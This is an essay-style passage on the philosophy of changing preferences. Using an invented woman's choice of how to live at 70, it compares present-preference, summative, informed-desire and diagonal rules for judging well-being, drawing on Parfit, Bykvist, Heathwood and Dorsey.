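# Judging outcomes by present or future preferences when preferences change

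## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People's preferences change over a lifetime, and new information explains only part of the change. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022) lists many events that can alter what someone fundamentally cares about, including choosing a career, becoming a parent, fighting in a war, converting to a religion and growing old. Such changes are a problem for the view, shared by many philosophers and economists, that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. If she wants one thing when she chooses and the opposite when the outcome arrives, we can't use this view to judge the outcome until we specify which of her preferences count. Philosophers have proposed several conflicting rules for deciding this.

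In an invented example, a 30-year-old woman must make an irreversible choice about how she will live at 70. She can put her savings into a boat and a share in a sailing business, which will give her an active old age, or into a small house near her sister, which will give her a quiet one. She rates each way of living with a number, which is positive if she favours it, negative if she disfavours it, and zero if she is neutral. Today she rates the active old age at +8 and the quiet one at +2. At 70, whatever she chose, she will rate the active one at −3 and the quiet one at +6.

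So at 30 she prefers the active old age by 6 points, and at 70 she will prefer the quiet one by 9. Even if she could forecast all four numbers perfectly, she would not know whether to act on her preferences at 30 or those at 70.

Her ratings of +8 and +2 are now-for-then preferences, meaning preferences she holds now about what happens at another time. The −3 and +6 are then-for-then preferences, which she will hold at 70 about her life at 70. The labels come from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he used them to state a normative requirement. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that each of us should have an overriding preference now for satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. Applied to the woman of 30, the requirement would override her +8 and +2. Hajdin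 remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc.

The label that fits a preference changes over time. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *Då-För-Nu Preferenser och Preferensutilitarism*, a Swedish paper that adapts Hare's scheme, points out that a preference about the future later becomes a past preference about the present. When the woman is 70, her old enthusiasm for sailing will be a preference she no longer has about the life she is then living.

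### The attitude matrix

Most cases have more than four numbers, and Bykvist lays them out in an attitude matrix. Each row stands for a time at which the person judges, and each column for a time in her life that she judges. Because the columns are times, not options, the example needs one matrix for each option.

| If she chooses the active old age | Her life at 30 | Her life at 70 |
|---|---|---|
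| Judged at 30 | *a* | +8 |
| Judged at 70 | *c* | −3 |

| If she chooses the quiet old age | Her life at 30 | Her life at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at 30 | *a* | +2 |
| Judged at 70 | *c* | +6 |

The letters stand for her attitudes to her life at 30. Their values do not matter here, assuming her life at 30 and her attitudes to it are the same under both options.

Each row shows how she rates her whole life at one age, and each column shows how she rates one period of it at every age. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how she rates each period while she is living it. The options differ only in the right-hand column. In the upper cell she prefers the active old age, 8 to 2, and in the lower cell, which is on the diagonal, she prefers the quiet one, 6 to −3. Bykvist defends judging each period by its diagonal cell, so he would count the quiet old age as better for her at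 70.

A zero in the matrix represents a neutral attitude, while an empty cell means that the person has no attitude at all, perhaps because she is too young to grasp what old age is like or too old to remember her youth.

Some of the matrix's simplifications matter to the argument. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes at each time are equally rational, informed and autonomous, and that attitudes held at the same time do not conflict. If the example follows him, nobody can dismiss the −3 as the fearfulness of old age or the +8 as the ignorance of youth. Real cases rarely meet these assumptions, but a rule that works only when one set of preferences is defective does not resolve the harder case in which neither is.

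The numbers also contain more information than we need to describe the conflict. We can show that the rankings reverse by comparing numbers only within each row. Saying that her +8 at 30 is a stronger attitude than her +6 at 70 assumes that a single scale measures her attitudes at both ages. That is a much bigger assumption, and some of the proposed rules require it.

### What kind of change is at issue

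Suppose that the woman comes to dislike the active old age because her doctor has told her that sailing will ruin her back. She wanted a healthy back all along, but her belief about how to keep it changed, and her preference changed with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the similar example of someone who prefers a toothpaste with fluoride because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well drop the preference if she stops believing this. Such cases raise no deep problem about whose preferences count. At 30 the woman should find out about her back, and if she does, she will no longer disagree with her later self.

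The hard case requires a change in a basic preference, which is a preference for something for its own sake and not as a means. In the example, she stops caring for adventure and starts caring for calm, and nothing she learns about boats or backs accounts for the reversal. New information may still contribute to such a change. If a friend drowns and she never again wants to be on the water, the news has caused the change, but she has not learned that sailing was a poor means to something else she wanted.

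Some writers hold that basic preferences never change and that apparent changes are superficial. The encyclopedia entry gives four arguments against them. Many successful explanations of behaviour appeal to changed preferences, for instance through habit or social imitation. Behaviour also varies with blood sugar, hormones and age. Most people can remember wanting things that no longer attract them. Finally, self-restraint is hard to understand unless a person can weaken some of her own appetites over time. The argument from successful explanations is probably the weakest, since a determined opponent can often explain the same behaviour by fixed tastes and changing circumstances. The argument from memory is harder to answer, because it would be odd to insist that an adult who has lost interest in childhood games has merely corrected her beliefs about them. The problem arises even if basic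 preferences rarely change.

Some preferences change with time whatever a person does, while others depend on the option she takes. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, studies the second kind with a matrix whose rows and columns are possible lives. Each row now gives the attitudes a person would have if she led a certain life, and each column gives the attitudes she would have towards a certain life in each of the lives open to her. The matrix below is for the woman in the example and includes only the attitudes she will have at 70.

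| Her attitudes at 70 | To the active old age | To the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| If she chose the active old age | −3 | +6 |
| If she chose the quiet old age | −3 | +6 |

The rows are identical because her choice does not affect her later preferences. At 30 she can treat those preferences as a fixed fact about the future. In Bykvist's own cases, about a career and a marriage, the rows differ, so a person cannot say what she will want later without first assuming that she has chosen one way or the other. Preferences can also change partly because of a choice and partly independently of it, and in real decisions about work or family they probably do.

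### Three questions about one choice

"Which old age should she choose?" can be a question about her well-being (which life is better for her), about rationality (which option she has most reason to take at 30), or about which outcome is better overall, counting everyone the choice affects. The literature often shifts between these questions without saying so, though an answer to one does not automatically answer the others.

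If reasons for action depend on what a person cares about now, the rational choice can differ from the one that is best for her well-being. Someone who accepts that view can grant that the quiet old age would be better for the woman and still deny that she is irrational to buy the boat. The paper *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* addresses only the question about rationality, which is whether the reasons I will have in ten years are also reasons for me to act now. Objectivists, who hold that reasons do not depend on the agent's concerns, typically answer yes. Subjectivists tie reasons to those concerns, so they have more to explain. The paper starts from the subjectivist side and argues that people are sometimes justified in treating their future reasons as already having authority.

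Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, first published in 1980, asks whether a person was prudent over his life as a whole. His example is a man who sets himself goals in his youth, attains them all, and in old age looks back on it all with disgust. The man did everything right according to his early idea of the good, but his later idea implies that he wasted his youth. Bricker thinks the notion of prudence requires a person's concept of the good without reference to a time, and the puzzle is how to derive that concept from preferences that change.

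In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist asks what it is prudentially right to do in the marriage case, and in his 2007 paper he asks which life is better for the person. Applying a result from one discussion to the other requires the premise that prudence consists in doing what is best for oneself. That premise is natural, but a defender of present reasons may reject it.

A person's preferences may also be a poor guide to her well-being. If the woman rates the active old age so highly partly because she promised her father to keep his business going, her +8 helps to predict what she will choose but is a poor measure of how good that life would be for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people choose partly out of commitment to traditions and moral rules, so the same preferences can hardly serve both as the basis of choice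 and as judgements of the chooser's own welfare. The ratings in the example are therefore best read as concerning only her own life.

What is better overall also depends on other people. Under preference utilitarianism, the view Hare argued for, an agent should do what best satisfies the preferences of everyone involved, each weighed by its strength. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives the example of a teacher who would like to cycle to work while two students wait for him. His preference for cycling has strength 4, and theirs against it have strengths 3 and 2. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he should take the car. This calculation assumes that different people's preferences can be measured on a common scale, which Rabinowicz calls highly contentious and grants only for the sake of the argument. The sister's wish to have the woman living nearby could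 likewise make the quiet old age better overall without making it any better for the woman herself.

### The desire theory of well-being

Changing preferences raise the most direct problem for the question about well-being, because one leading theory defines well-being in terms of preferences. According to the desire theory of well-being, a life goes well for someone to the extent that her desires are satisfied. Bykvist's 2007 paper gives the usual version in two principles. A thing is good for a person if and only if she wants it, and it is better for her than another thing if and only if she prefers it to the other. Both principles concern what is good for its own sake, so the theory can allow that a visit to the dentist, which hardly anyone desires for itself, is good as a means.

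The principle about goodness needs revising. Most people want not to have a headache, in the sense that they prefer not having one to having one, but the mere absence of a headache is not a positive good in their lives. If it were, a person could improve her life by making herself want the absence of various pains and then satisfying those wants. Bykvist therefore replaces wanting with favouring, which means having a positive attitude to a thing, not just preferring it to its absence. This is why the zero point in the matrix matters, since at 70 the woman will dislike the active old age, not just like it less than the quiet one.

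"Satisfied" also has a technical sense here. A desire is satisfied when the desired event happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. Rønnow-Rasmussen takes this account from the philosopher Richard Brandt and defends it against the objection that a past desire can no longer be satisfied. If the account is right, the boat can satisfy, when the woman is 70, a desire that she had at 30 and has since lost. That leaves the question of when she would benefit. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* starts from this kind of case, in which the desire and the desired event do not overlap in time.

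Defenders of the theory also differ over what has value. On the object version, the active old age itself is good for her, because she favours it. On the satisfaction version, the combination of her favouring it and its coming about is good. The object version seems to have more difficulty when attitudes shift, since its defenders have to explain what happens to a thing's value once nobody wants it any more. Some of them hold that the value would stay the same even if preferences changed, and Rønnow-Rasmussen says he cannot see how they could show this.

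The principle about betterness implies that the active old age is better for the woman, because she prefers it at 30, and that the quiet one is better for her, because she prefers it at 70. Without some restriction on which preferences count, the theory contradicts itself. It could avoid the contradiction by making well-being relative to times, so that the active old age is better for her relative to 30 and the quiet one better relative to 70. Bykvist considers this reply for a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a person favours an adventurous youth while young and a quiet old age while old. He rejects it because it leaves no stable answer to whether the person's life is getting better or worse. The problem seems just as serious for the woman of 30, who wanted to know which life would be better for her and has only been given her own two rankings again.

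Counting only ideal preferences, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well, does not help much either. These preferences still depend on her character, which changes. Defining them as what she would want if she cared only about truly valuable things would make them stable, but the theory would then judge outcomes entirely by what is valuable, regardless of her attitudes.

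Theories that give attitudes only part of the weight face the same problem. Bykvist mentions endorsement theories, on which a life is good for someone when it has objective worth and she endorses it. If both old ages are equally worthwhile and preferences break the tie, we still have to decide whether her preferences at 30 or at 70 do so. Unequal worth resolves the conflict only when the gap is large. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory adds points for objective worth to the woman's ratings. The active old age leads by 6 points in her ratings at 30 and trails by 9 at 70, so the totals at both ages favor the same old age only if the active one's objective worth exceeds the quiet one's by more than 9 points or falls short of it by more than 6.

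A theory of welfare avoids the problem entirely only if it implies that a person's attitudes make no difference to how well her life goes. A theory that identifies welfare with material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare would avoid it. A theory that identifies welfare with happiness might too, unless it defines pleasure as an experience towards which one has a positive attitude, since the woman's changing attitudes would then affect her welfare. But a theory of material welfare may rank possessions above things that matter more, and a defender of a happiness theory has to explain what is wrong with an arrangement under which people are oppressed and content.

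## Adding up every satisfied desire in a life

A desire theorist who does not want to favour either of the woman's ages can simply count everything. Every desire she ever has goes into one sum, whether she has it at 30 or at 70, and the better life is the one with the higher total. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls theories that add desires in this way Summative. Each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, and the size of the number depends on the intensity of the desire. Written out, the value of a life is

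*W* = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + *s*₃*v*₃ + …

where each *v* is the strength of one desire and each *s* is +1 if the desired thing happens and −1 if it does not. Parfit adds that the choice of unit makes no difference, provided that we can compare the strengths of different desires. So this rule does need a single scale for the woman's attitudes at 30 and at 70.

Most desire theorists restrict the sum to basic preferences. Parfit also considers leaving out desires that are not about the person's own life. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to be dying, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and then forgetting the meeting. If the stranger recovers years later, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. But this restriction may exclude too much, since a devoted fan seems to gain something when her team wins. The problems below arise even if we count only basic preferences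 about one's own life.

Suppose we count only the attitude of the woman choosing between the two old ages to the one she gets, once for when she is younger and once for when she is old. The active old age scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the quiet one 2 + 6 = 8, so the quiet one is better for her. We could instead count her attitude once for every year she holds it. If she keeps her early ratings for 35 years and her later ones for 10, the active old age scores 35 × 8 − 10 × 3 = 250 and the quiet one 35 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 130. Counting by years reverses the verdict, even though her attitudes are the same. Heathwood (2014) notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that desire theorists disagree about whether duration matters in its own right, and Parfit suspects that letting the duration of past desires count is a weakness.

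### Desires that have died

Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), but had given it up by 1982, when he published "Two Concepts of Utility". That paper, as quoted by Heathwood, calls changes in desire over time the theory's "fundamental difficulty". A person may now want an event that he did not want in the past, and may wish afterward that it had not happened. A desire theorist has to derive a single answer about whether the event is good for him from at least these three attitudes.

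Brandt came to think that no version of the theory could do this satisfactorily, so he turned to a happiness theory, which he thought gave a coherent account of how to improve another person's life. This is a sensible test, because a friend who wants to benefit someone with unstable desires needs to know what to aim at, and she cannot work that out from the instruction to satisfy his desires.

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) uses two cases to show why the obvious fixes fail. In one, a man has wanted all his life to hear rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the birthday, his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening instead. Adding up his satisfied desires seems to imply that playing rock would do him more good, and Heathwood objects that this amounts to force-feeding people things they no longer want.

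The sum has this implication only if the old desire was stronger or its long duration counts. If the two desires are equally strong and each counts once, the total is the same whichever music he gets, because one desire is satisfied and the other frustrated. But a tie seems wrong too, because on the night he wants easy listening and has no wish to hear rock.

The natural fix is to ignore past desires and count only present ones. Heathwood's other case is an objection to this proposal. A man wants pushpin, a simple children's game, but the desire will last only one more day, and for the rest of his life he will want poetry. Giving him pushpin for life is not better for him than giving him poetry for life. Adding up all his desires gives the right answer here, since thousands of days of wanting poetry outweigh one day of wanting pushpin. A successful fix therefore has to disregard the decades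 of wanting rock without also disregarding the decades of wanting poetry. Heathwood thinks this is possible if we count a desire only when the person gets its object while wanting it, so Brandt's pessimism is premature unless that proposal also fails.

Heathwood's later survey describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. If he will not spend the following years regretting that he stayed on the ground, it seems to be in his interest not to jump, perhaps no matter how strong the old desire was or how long he had it. If that is right, giving less weight to desires a person no longer has will not fix the sum, because even a small weight would let a sufficiently strong or long-held past desire outweigh a present aversion.

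Desires that end with the person's death are harder to dismiss. Parfit imagines a father who strongly wants to be a successful parent, but whose children's lives go badly after he dies because of mistakes he made in raising them. Parfit argues that a desire theorist should say the father had a worse life. If the same failure would have been bad for him while he was alive in exile and unaware of it, his death makes no difference, because it only ensures that he never finds out.

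But the father never stopped wanting to be a good parent, whereas the man with the birthday now wants something else. So one can accept Parfit's verdict about the father and still think the other man's earlier desire for rock no longer counts.

Dementia is a difficult case partly because a patient may lose a desire she once held firmly without ever having reconsidered it. Some theorists appeal to such past desires to argue that dying is in the best interests of certain patients. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins examines three ways of arguing for this conclusion, finds flaws in each, and rejects it.

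### Desires created in order to satisfy them

A desire counts the same wherever it came from, so anyone can raise a person's total by giving her new desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit's best-known objection to Summative theories relies on this. In his example, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning afterward, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The desire and the dose are neither pleasant nor painful, although the desire would become extremely painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour. You would prefer not to become an addict and would later regret having become one, but only mildly, because the main inconvenience is carrying supplies, as a diabetic does.

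If the morning desire has a strength of 50 and the unfulfilled wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 5, each day adds 45 points and a year adds 16,425. A Summative theorist must conclude that the injection greatly benefits you. Parfit finds this implausible, and most readers probably agree.

One repair is to leave out any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain intensely desires not to be in pain, and would prefer not to have this desire. If the theory leaves it out, it implies that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. His reply depends on his view that a sensation is painful because the person does not want it. Someone who thinks pain is a distinctive feeling could say that the sufferer wants to be rid of the feeling and does not object to the desire.

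A stricter repair is to count only desires that the person positively wants to have. Heathwood objects that satisfying desires would then not benefit animals, or people who live in the moment and never reflect on their desires. He is more hopeful about distinguishing what a person finds truly appealing from what she is merely disposed to pursue. The drug as Parfit describes it does not really appeal to the addict, so a theory that counts only desires for what is truly appealing could ignore the morning desires.

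That seems to me the best reply to the case as Parfit wrote it.

It is less effective if the drug makes the injection truly appealing. Defenders of adding up satisfied desires can then say that the addict benefits, much as someone does by taking up a hobby.

Parfit favors replacing the sum with global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction. There is no need to count the morning desires separately, because you took them into account in forming that preference.

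His other example compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. Suppose a superb day is worth 100 points and a barely good day is worth 1. Fifty superb years total 1,825,000 points. The long life matches that total after 5,000 years and then exceeds it. Someone who prefers the fifty-year life as a whole can reject the conclusion that the longer life is better.

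Some people have no global preferences, and some could not form any. Heathwood suggests that a theorist might ask which whole lives such people would want if they had global preferences. He also reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer question whether a global desire should always override a conflicting local one.

A more serious difficulty for the problem of changing preferences is that global preferences change too. Parfit's addict avoids this difficulty because she holds the same global preference before and after the injection. But Bricker's man approved of his whole plan of life in his youth and looked back on it with disgust in old age. In a case from Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, a billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city, a career and a circle of friends that do not appeal to you at all, and to give you a pill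 that will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. You prefer your old life as a whole before you take the pill and may well prefer the new one afterwards. A global theory needs a further rule to determine which of these preferences counts.

### Whether a new satisfied desire is a gain

The addiction case raises the more general question of whether giving someone a desire and then satisfying it benefits her at all. John Rawls objected that anyone who accepts a desire-based theory of value must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise greater satisfaction overall. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, takes up Brian Barry's 1989 reply that Rawls had misinterpreted the theory. On Barry's reading, the good is satisfying the wants a person actually has, and a theorist can hold this while remaining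 "neutral about making satisfied desires".

Dietz calls this the reactive view. On the opposing proactive view, a person is better off if she acquires a new desire and then satisfies it. The summing theory is proactive, since every satisfied desire raises the total.

Some ordinary cases support the proactive view. Introducing a friend to a hobby that she comes to love seems to benefit her, and a person who cares about almost nothing seems to lack something. Dietz adds that death would deprive newborn babies and some carefree teenagers of a great deal, even though they have no significant desires about their distant future. A proactive theorist can explain this loss by the satisfied desires they would have gone on to have, while a reactive theorist seems able to count only the desires they already have.

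Against this, Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to see what she gains. We may react differently to the hobby and the tree because hobbies usually bring enjoyment, skill and company, while Kate gets only the match between her desire and the colour of a tree. If so, the hobby does not show that a satisfied desire is good in itself. Dietz also cites Connie Rosati's idea that a person's good must suit her. Hypnosis or brain surgery could make someone care about almost anything, but Rosati would object that this makes her suit the thing, when the thing should suit her.

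The reactive view is nevertheless hard to state consistently. Dietz imagines that someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, owning the book would benefit her now that she wants it. A bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming and could not prevent it would also benefit her by ordering the book in advance. But if getting the book adds 5 points to her lifetime total, the hypnosis and the book together leave her 5 points better off than if nobody had interfered, a result the reactive view was supposed to rule out.

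One way to avoid this problem is antifrustrationism, versions of which Fehige and Toby Handfield defend. On a simple version, a satisfied desire is worth nothing and a frustrated one has negative value. The bystander then benefits the woman by saving her from a loss of 5 points, and the hypnosis gives her no gain. This also gives the right answer about Parfit's addict, whose morning desires add nothing and whose wish to be cured goes unfulfilled. But it also implies that no life can score above zero, and that a long, rich life with a single disappointment scores lower than a life without any desires. Dietz concludes that all the formulations of the reactive view he examines have significant drawbacks.

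### Replacing one desire with another

Someone can also replace a desire instead of adding one. In Dorsey's *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or take a pill that will permanently change her desires so that she prefers to remain a pilot. Yu's *Hidden Desires* (2022) adds the assumptions that she would pass the tests and that the new desire would be as strong as the old one. Either way, she ends up with one satisfied desire of the same strength, so the sums are equal. She therefore seems to have equal prudential reason to choose either, yet most people would think she ought to take the tests.

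Dorsey avoids this conclusion by separating the amount of welfare a person has from her prudential reasons. He holds that these reasons come from a list of the things that are good for her given her preferences, ranked by how strongly she prefers them, and not from the total welfare she would reach. Faith's list includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot. Taking the pill only changes the list, so he calls it "aprudent", meaning that prudence counts neither for nor against it, whereas he considers failing to become an astronaut imprudent. A defender of the sum could accept all this, because Dorsey's claims are about rationality and leave the sum in place as a measure of well-being.

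Yu objects that people sometimes have prudential reasons to change what they want. Someone who prefers Japanese food might love Burmese food if she tried it. A person with no musical talent might have a miserable life as a violinist but a happy one as an engineer. A man who longs to be taller would be better off wanting the height he has. Dorsey has a fairly good answer to the first two cases, because the diner already wants to enjoy her dinner and the would-be violinist presumably already wants to avoid poverty and low self-esteem. The third case is harder, since the man cannot satisfy his desire to be taller. Dorsey considers allowing welfare totals to generate very weak reasons, though, and a weak reason might be enough if there is no reason against the change.

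Yu's own solution still adds up satisfied desires, but it includes desires that the description of the case omits. Faith probably wants to keep the desires that are central to her identity, and does not want a drug to alter her mind. Taking the pill would frustrate these desires, so the totals are no longer equal.

This works as a tie-breaker, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from Richard Arneson, in which a man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of them and read science obsessively and happily for the rest of his life. The essay stipulates that he would gain more from the new desires than he would lose on the old ones, even counting any hidden desires. Anyone who judges a life by its total of satisfied desires must then say that the pill is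 better for him, however much he hates the prospect. The essay denies that it is better for him if he cares more about his attachments than about his overall satisfaction, because the desires that would favour the pill will never exist unless he takes it.

### Counting only informed desires

Many desire theorists would respond to these cases by saying that actual desires are the wrong ones to add up. Henry Sidgwick had already considered the proposal that a person's good is what he would desire if he could perfectly forecast what getting it would be like. In 1979, Brandt proposed counting "rational" desires, roughly those a person would keep after confronting the relevant facts and logic. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt required knowledge only of established facts, whereas Sidgwick asked for a perfect forecast. The economist John Harsanyi made a person's own preferences the ultimate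 test of what is good for him, but he too meant informed preferences.

The proposal is designed for cases of ignorance. In Heathwood's example, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably not want the pie.

However, the sum can account for the pie case without idealising any desires. Suppose eating the slice satisfies a desire of strength 6 and the resulting illness frustrates desires with a total strength of 20. Eating it is then good for him in itself but bad for him overall, by 14 points. So a desire theorist may not need the proposal even in the case that suits it best.

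The people in the cases that cause problems for adding up satisfied desires already know the relevant facts. The man with the birthday knows what rock and easy listening sound like. Parfit's addict knows what the drug does and still wakes up craving it. Heathwood remarks that desire theorists appeal to ideal desires to answer almost any objection, but he sees nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing what he wants for its own sake. Dorsey makes the same point by imagining a pill that changes a person's ideal preferences along with her actual ones, or a person who is fully informed both before and after taking it.

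The best defence of the proposal is that a fully informed person would also know how her tastes were going to change. The birthday man might have stopped planning for rock at 40 if he had known what he would want at 50, provided he wanted rock only on the assumption that he would still enjoy it. But someone who learns that she will lose a cherished conviction may hold on to it more firmly, or try to prevent the change. The information affects her present desires only through the other things she now cares about, and those can change too.

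Idealisation also has problems. James Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him some now would not benefit him, since he has not acquired the taste. The standard response is to ask what his informed self would want his actual self to have. Heathwood replies that the informed self might despise the actual one and wish him ill. Stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual one looks circular, because the theory would then define a person's good in terms of a desire for that person's good.

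Even a well-disposed adviser would not settle the woman's choice between the two ways of spending her old age, because the advice may depend on the adviser's age. An informed version of her at 30 knows that she will come to love calm, but still wants adventure and may recommend the boat. An informed version of her at 70 remembers what sailing meant to her, but may recommend the house near her sister. To choose between the two advisers, a desire theorist has to decide whether her preferences at 30 or at 70 should determine how she spends her last years.

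## Judging by the preferences held now

The present-preference rule ranks outcomes by the preferences held at the time of judging. At 30, the woman choosing how to live at 70 rates the active old age +8 and the quiet one +2. Under this rule, she should side with the adviser who shares her present outlook and buy the boat. The −3 and +6 she will feel at 70 matter only as much as she cares about them now.

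In the attitude matrix, she uses only the row for her present age, so she needs no common scale for her attitudes at 30 and at 70. Bricker describes the same procedure for an agent who cares only about the preferences he has when he acts. The agent ranks whole possible worlds and acts to bring about the highest-ranked one still open to him. These worlds include his later attitudes, so he can take them into account. If the woman dreads becoming a miserable old sailor, her +8 already reflects that dread.

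### Why present values might decide

The best argument for the rule is that people's values are mostly about the world, not about their own satisfaction. As Parfit observes, people who help a stranger usually do so because the stranger needs help, not because they want to help. One of Parfit's strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed. If he learned that he would lose interest in the city next year, he would not conclude that its destruction mattered less, because his desire is about Venice rather than about himself.

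A person also has to choose by the values she has when she chooses. At 30, the woman can give weight to what she will want at 70, but only because of something she cares about at 30. Parfit quotes Bernard Williams's remark that "the correct perspective on one's life is from now". *Prudence and Perdurance* adds that a whole life is a poor candidate for the thing that has reasons to act, because people want something at one time and its opposite at another, so a person considered as her whole life has massively inconsistent desires.

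Although she must decide at 30, she can still give weight to her later preferences under this rule. She may care a great deal at 30 about letting her older self live as she likes. If so, her ratings would be different, and she could buy the house while still following the rule. The rule goes against her later preferences only if she does not now care enough about them.

Judging by present preferences is most plausible for convictions. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he thinks those future values are worthless, giving them equal weight would mean treating his own convictions as mere tastes. He would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless the benefits to his present aims were large enough. Parfit considers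 this clearly irrational. A person can admit that he may one day stop believing something, but while he believes it he has to treat it as true.

The young man might instead expect to grow wiser, in which case he should defer to his later judgement. Deferring in this way is compatible with the rule because, as Parfit points out, someone who already knows what he will come to think, and believes that he will be right, has in effect changed his mind.

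The woman's case is less clear, because she can prefer adventure without thinking anything is wrong with calm. If her preference is only a taste, she cannot dismiss her later taste as an error.

### The self-interest theory and the present-aim theory

The best-known defence of something like this rule is in Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit contrasts two theories about what people have reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. Combined with a desire theory of well-being, this means she should do whatever will best fulfil all her desires throughout her life. According to the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do whatever will best achieve the aims she has at the time of acting.

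The simplest version of the present-aim theory takes a person's aims as they are and criticises only her choice of means. A deliberative version uses the aims she would have if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit prefers a critical version, on which some aims are irrational in themselves and others may be rationally required. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the normal way, but is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about either day. On the critical version, his indifference gives him no good reason to choose the agony.

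The two theories conflict when someone cares about something else more than her own interests. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several people, when he could have let them die and had a good life without remorse. He most wants to save them, so his choice is rational on the present-aim theory and irrational on the self-interest theory. A self-interest theorist could reply that concern for one's own interests is more rational than any other concern, but it is hard to see why it should be more rational than wanting to save lives or make a scientific discovery.

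A better reply is that the force of a reason extends over time. The woman will have a reason at 70 to want the quiet old age, so she also has that reason at 30. Parfit responds with an analogy between "I" and "now". The self-interest theorist thinks the woman may ask why she should give weight to her sister's aims, which are not hers. A present-aim theorist can likewise ask why she should give weight now to aims that are not hers now. Someone who is impartial between people and between times can reject both questions, and a present-aim theorist can accept both. The self-interest theorist accepts only the first, so he needs an argument for counting all of a person's own aims, whenever she has them, that does not also show that she should count everyone else's.

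He can answer that the woman at 70 will be the same person as the woman at 30, while her sister is someone else. Parfit grants that the analogy is only formal, since times are not like people. So the analogy alone does not refute the self-interest theory, but it shows that a theorist who allows people to favour themselves cannot assume that they must be neutral between times.

### Desires that are already past

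If it does not matter when a person has a desire, her past desires should count too. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did later stop, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. The question is whether his past desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

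A self-interest theorist who insists on neutrality between times has to say that the person has a strong reason to do what he most wanted for seventeen years. Most people would find that hard to believe. But if the theorist says that past desires no longer count, he admits that the timing of a desire can matter. He then has to explain why a person may ignore her past desires because she does not have them now, but may not ignore her future desires, which she does not have now either.

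He might say that people can ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. That does not apply to the poet, whose opinion of poetry stayed the same. And if a change of mind is a good enough reason to ignore past values, Nagel's young man can use it to ignore the future values he now rejects.

Counting past desires is harder to accept when they lasted a long time. In another of Parfit's cases, a man works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If both the strength and the duration of desires matter, the self-interest theorist may have to conclude that it would be irrational for the man to stop paying, even though he will never again want to pay.

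Some philosophers accept that past desires count. Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying a desire a person no longer holds affects her well-being. Dorsey argues in *Prudence and past selves* (2018) that people can benefit their past selves in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence have trouble accommodating this. He has also argued, roughly, that a person who expects her future self to cooperate with her present projects owes something similar to her past self. This would give the retired campaigner some reason to keep paying into the fund, since for fifty years he counted on his later self to carry on.

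Dorsey opposes what he calls univocal accounts of prudential rationality. If he is right, a person can owe her past self something without owing it equal treatment with her future self. The poet might then have a weak reason to write an occasional poem, which is much easier to believe than that he should restart his abandoned career. But even a weak reason seems doubtful to anyone who thinks the poet's lost ambition should no longer count.

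A different reply, which treats past and future desires alike but still ignores the poet's, comes from Bykvist. He wrote about such preferences in *The moral relevance of past preferences* (2003) and later proposed judging each period by its diagonal cell. The young poet's wish about his forties is off the diagonal because he no longer has it in his forties, while the woman's preference at 70 for a quiet life at 70 is on it.

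If that principle is defensible, the argument from past desires refutes the claim that the timing of a desire never matters, but it does not refute every reason for counting what a person will want. The poet may give up poetry, but that alone does not establish the present-preference rule.

### The Russian and his later self

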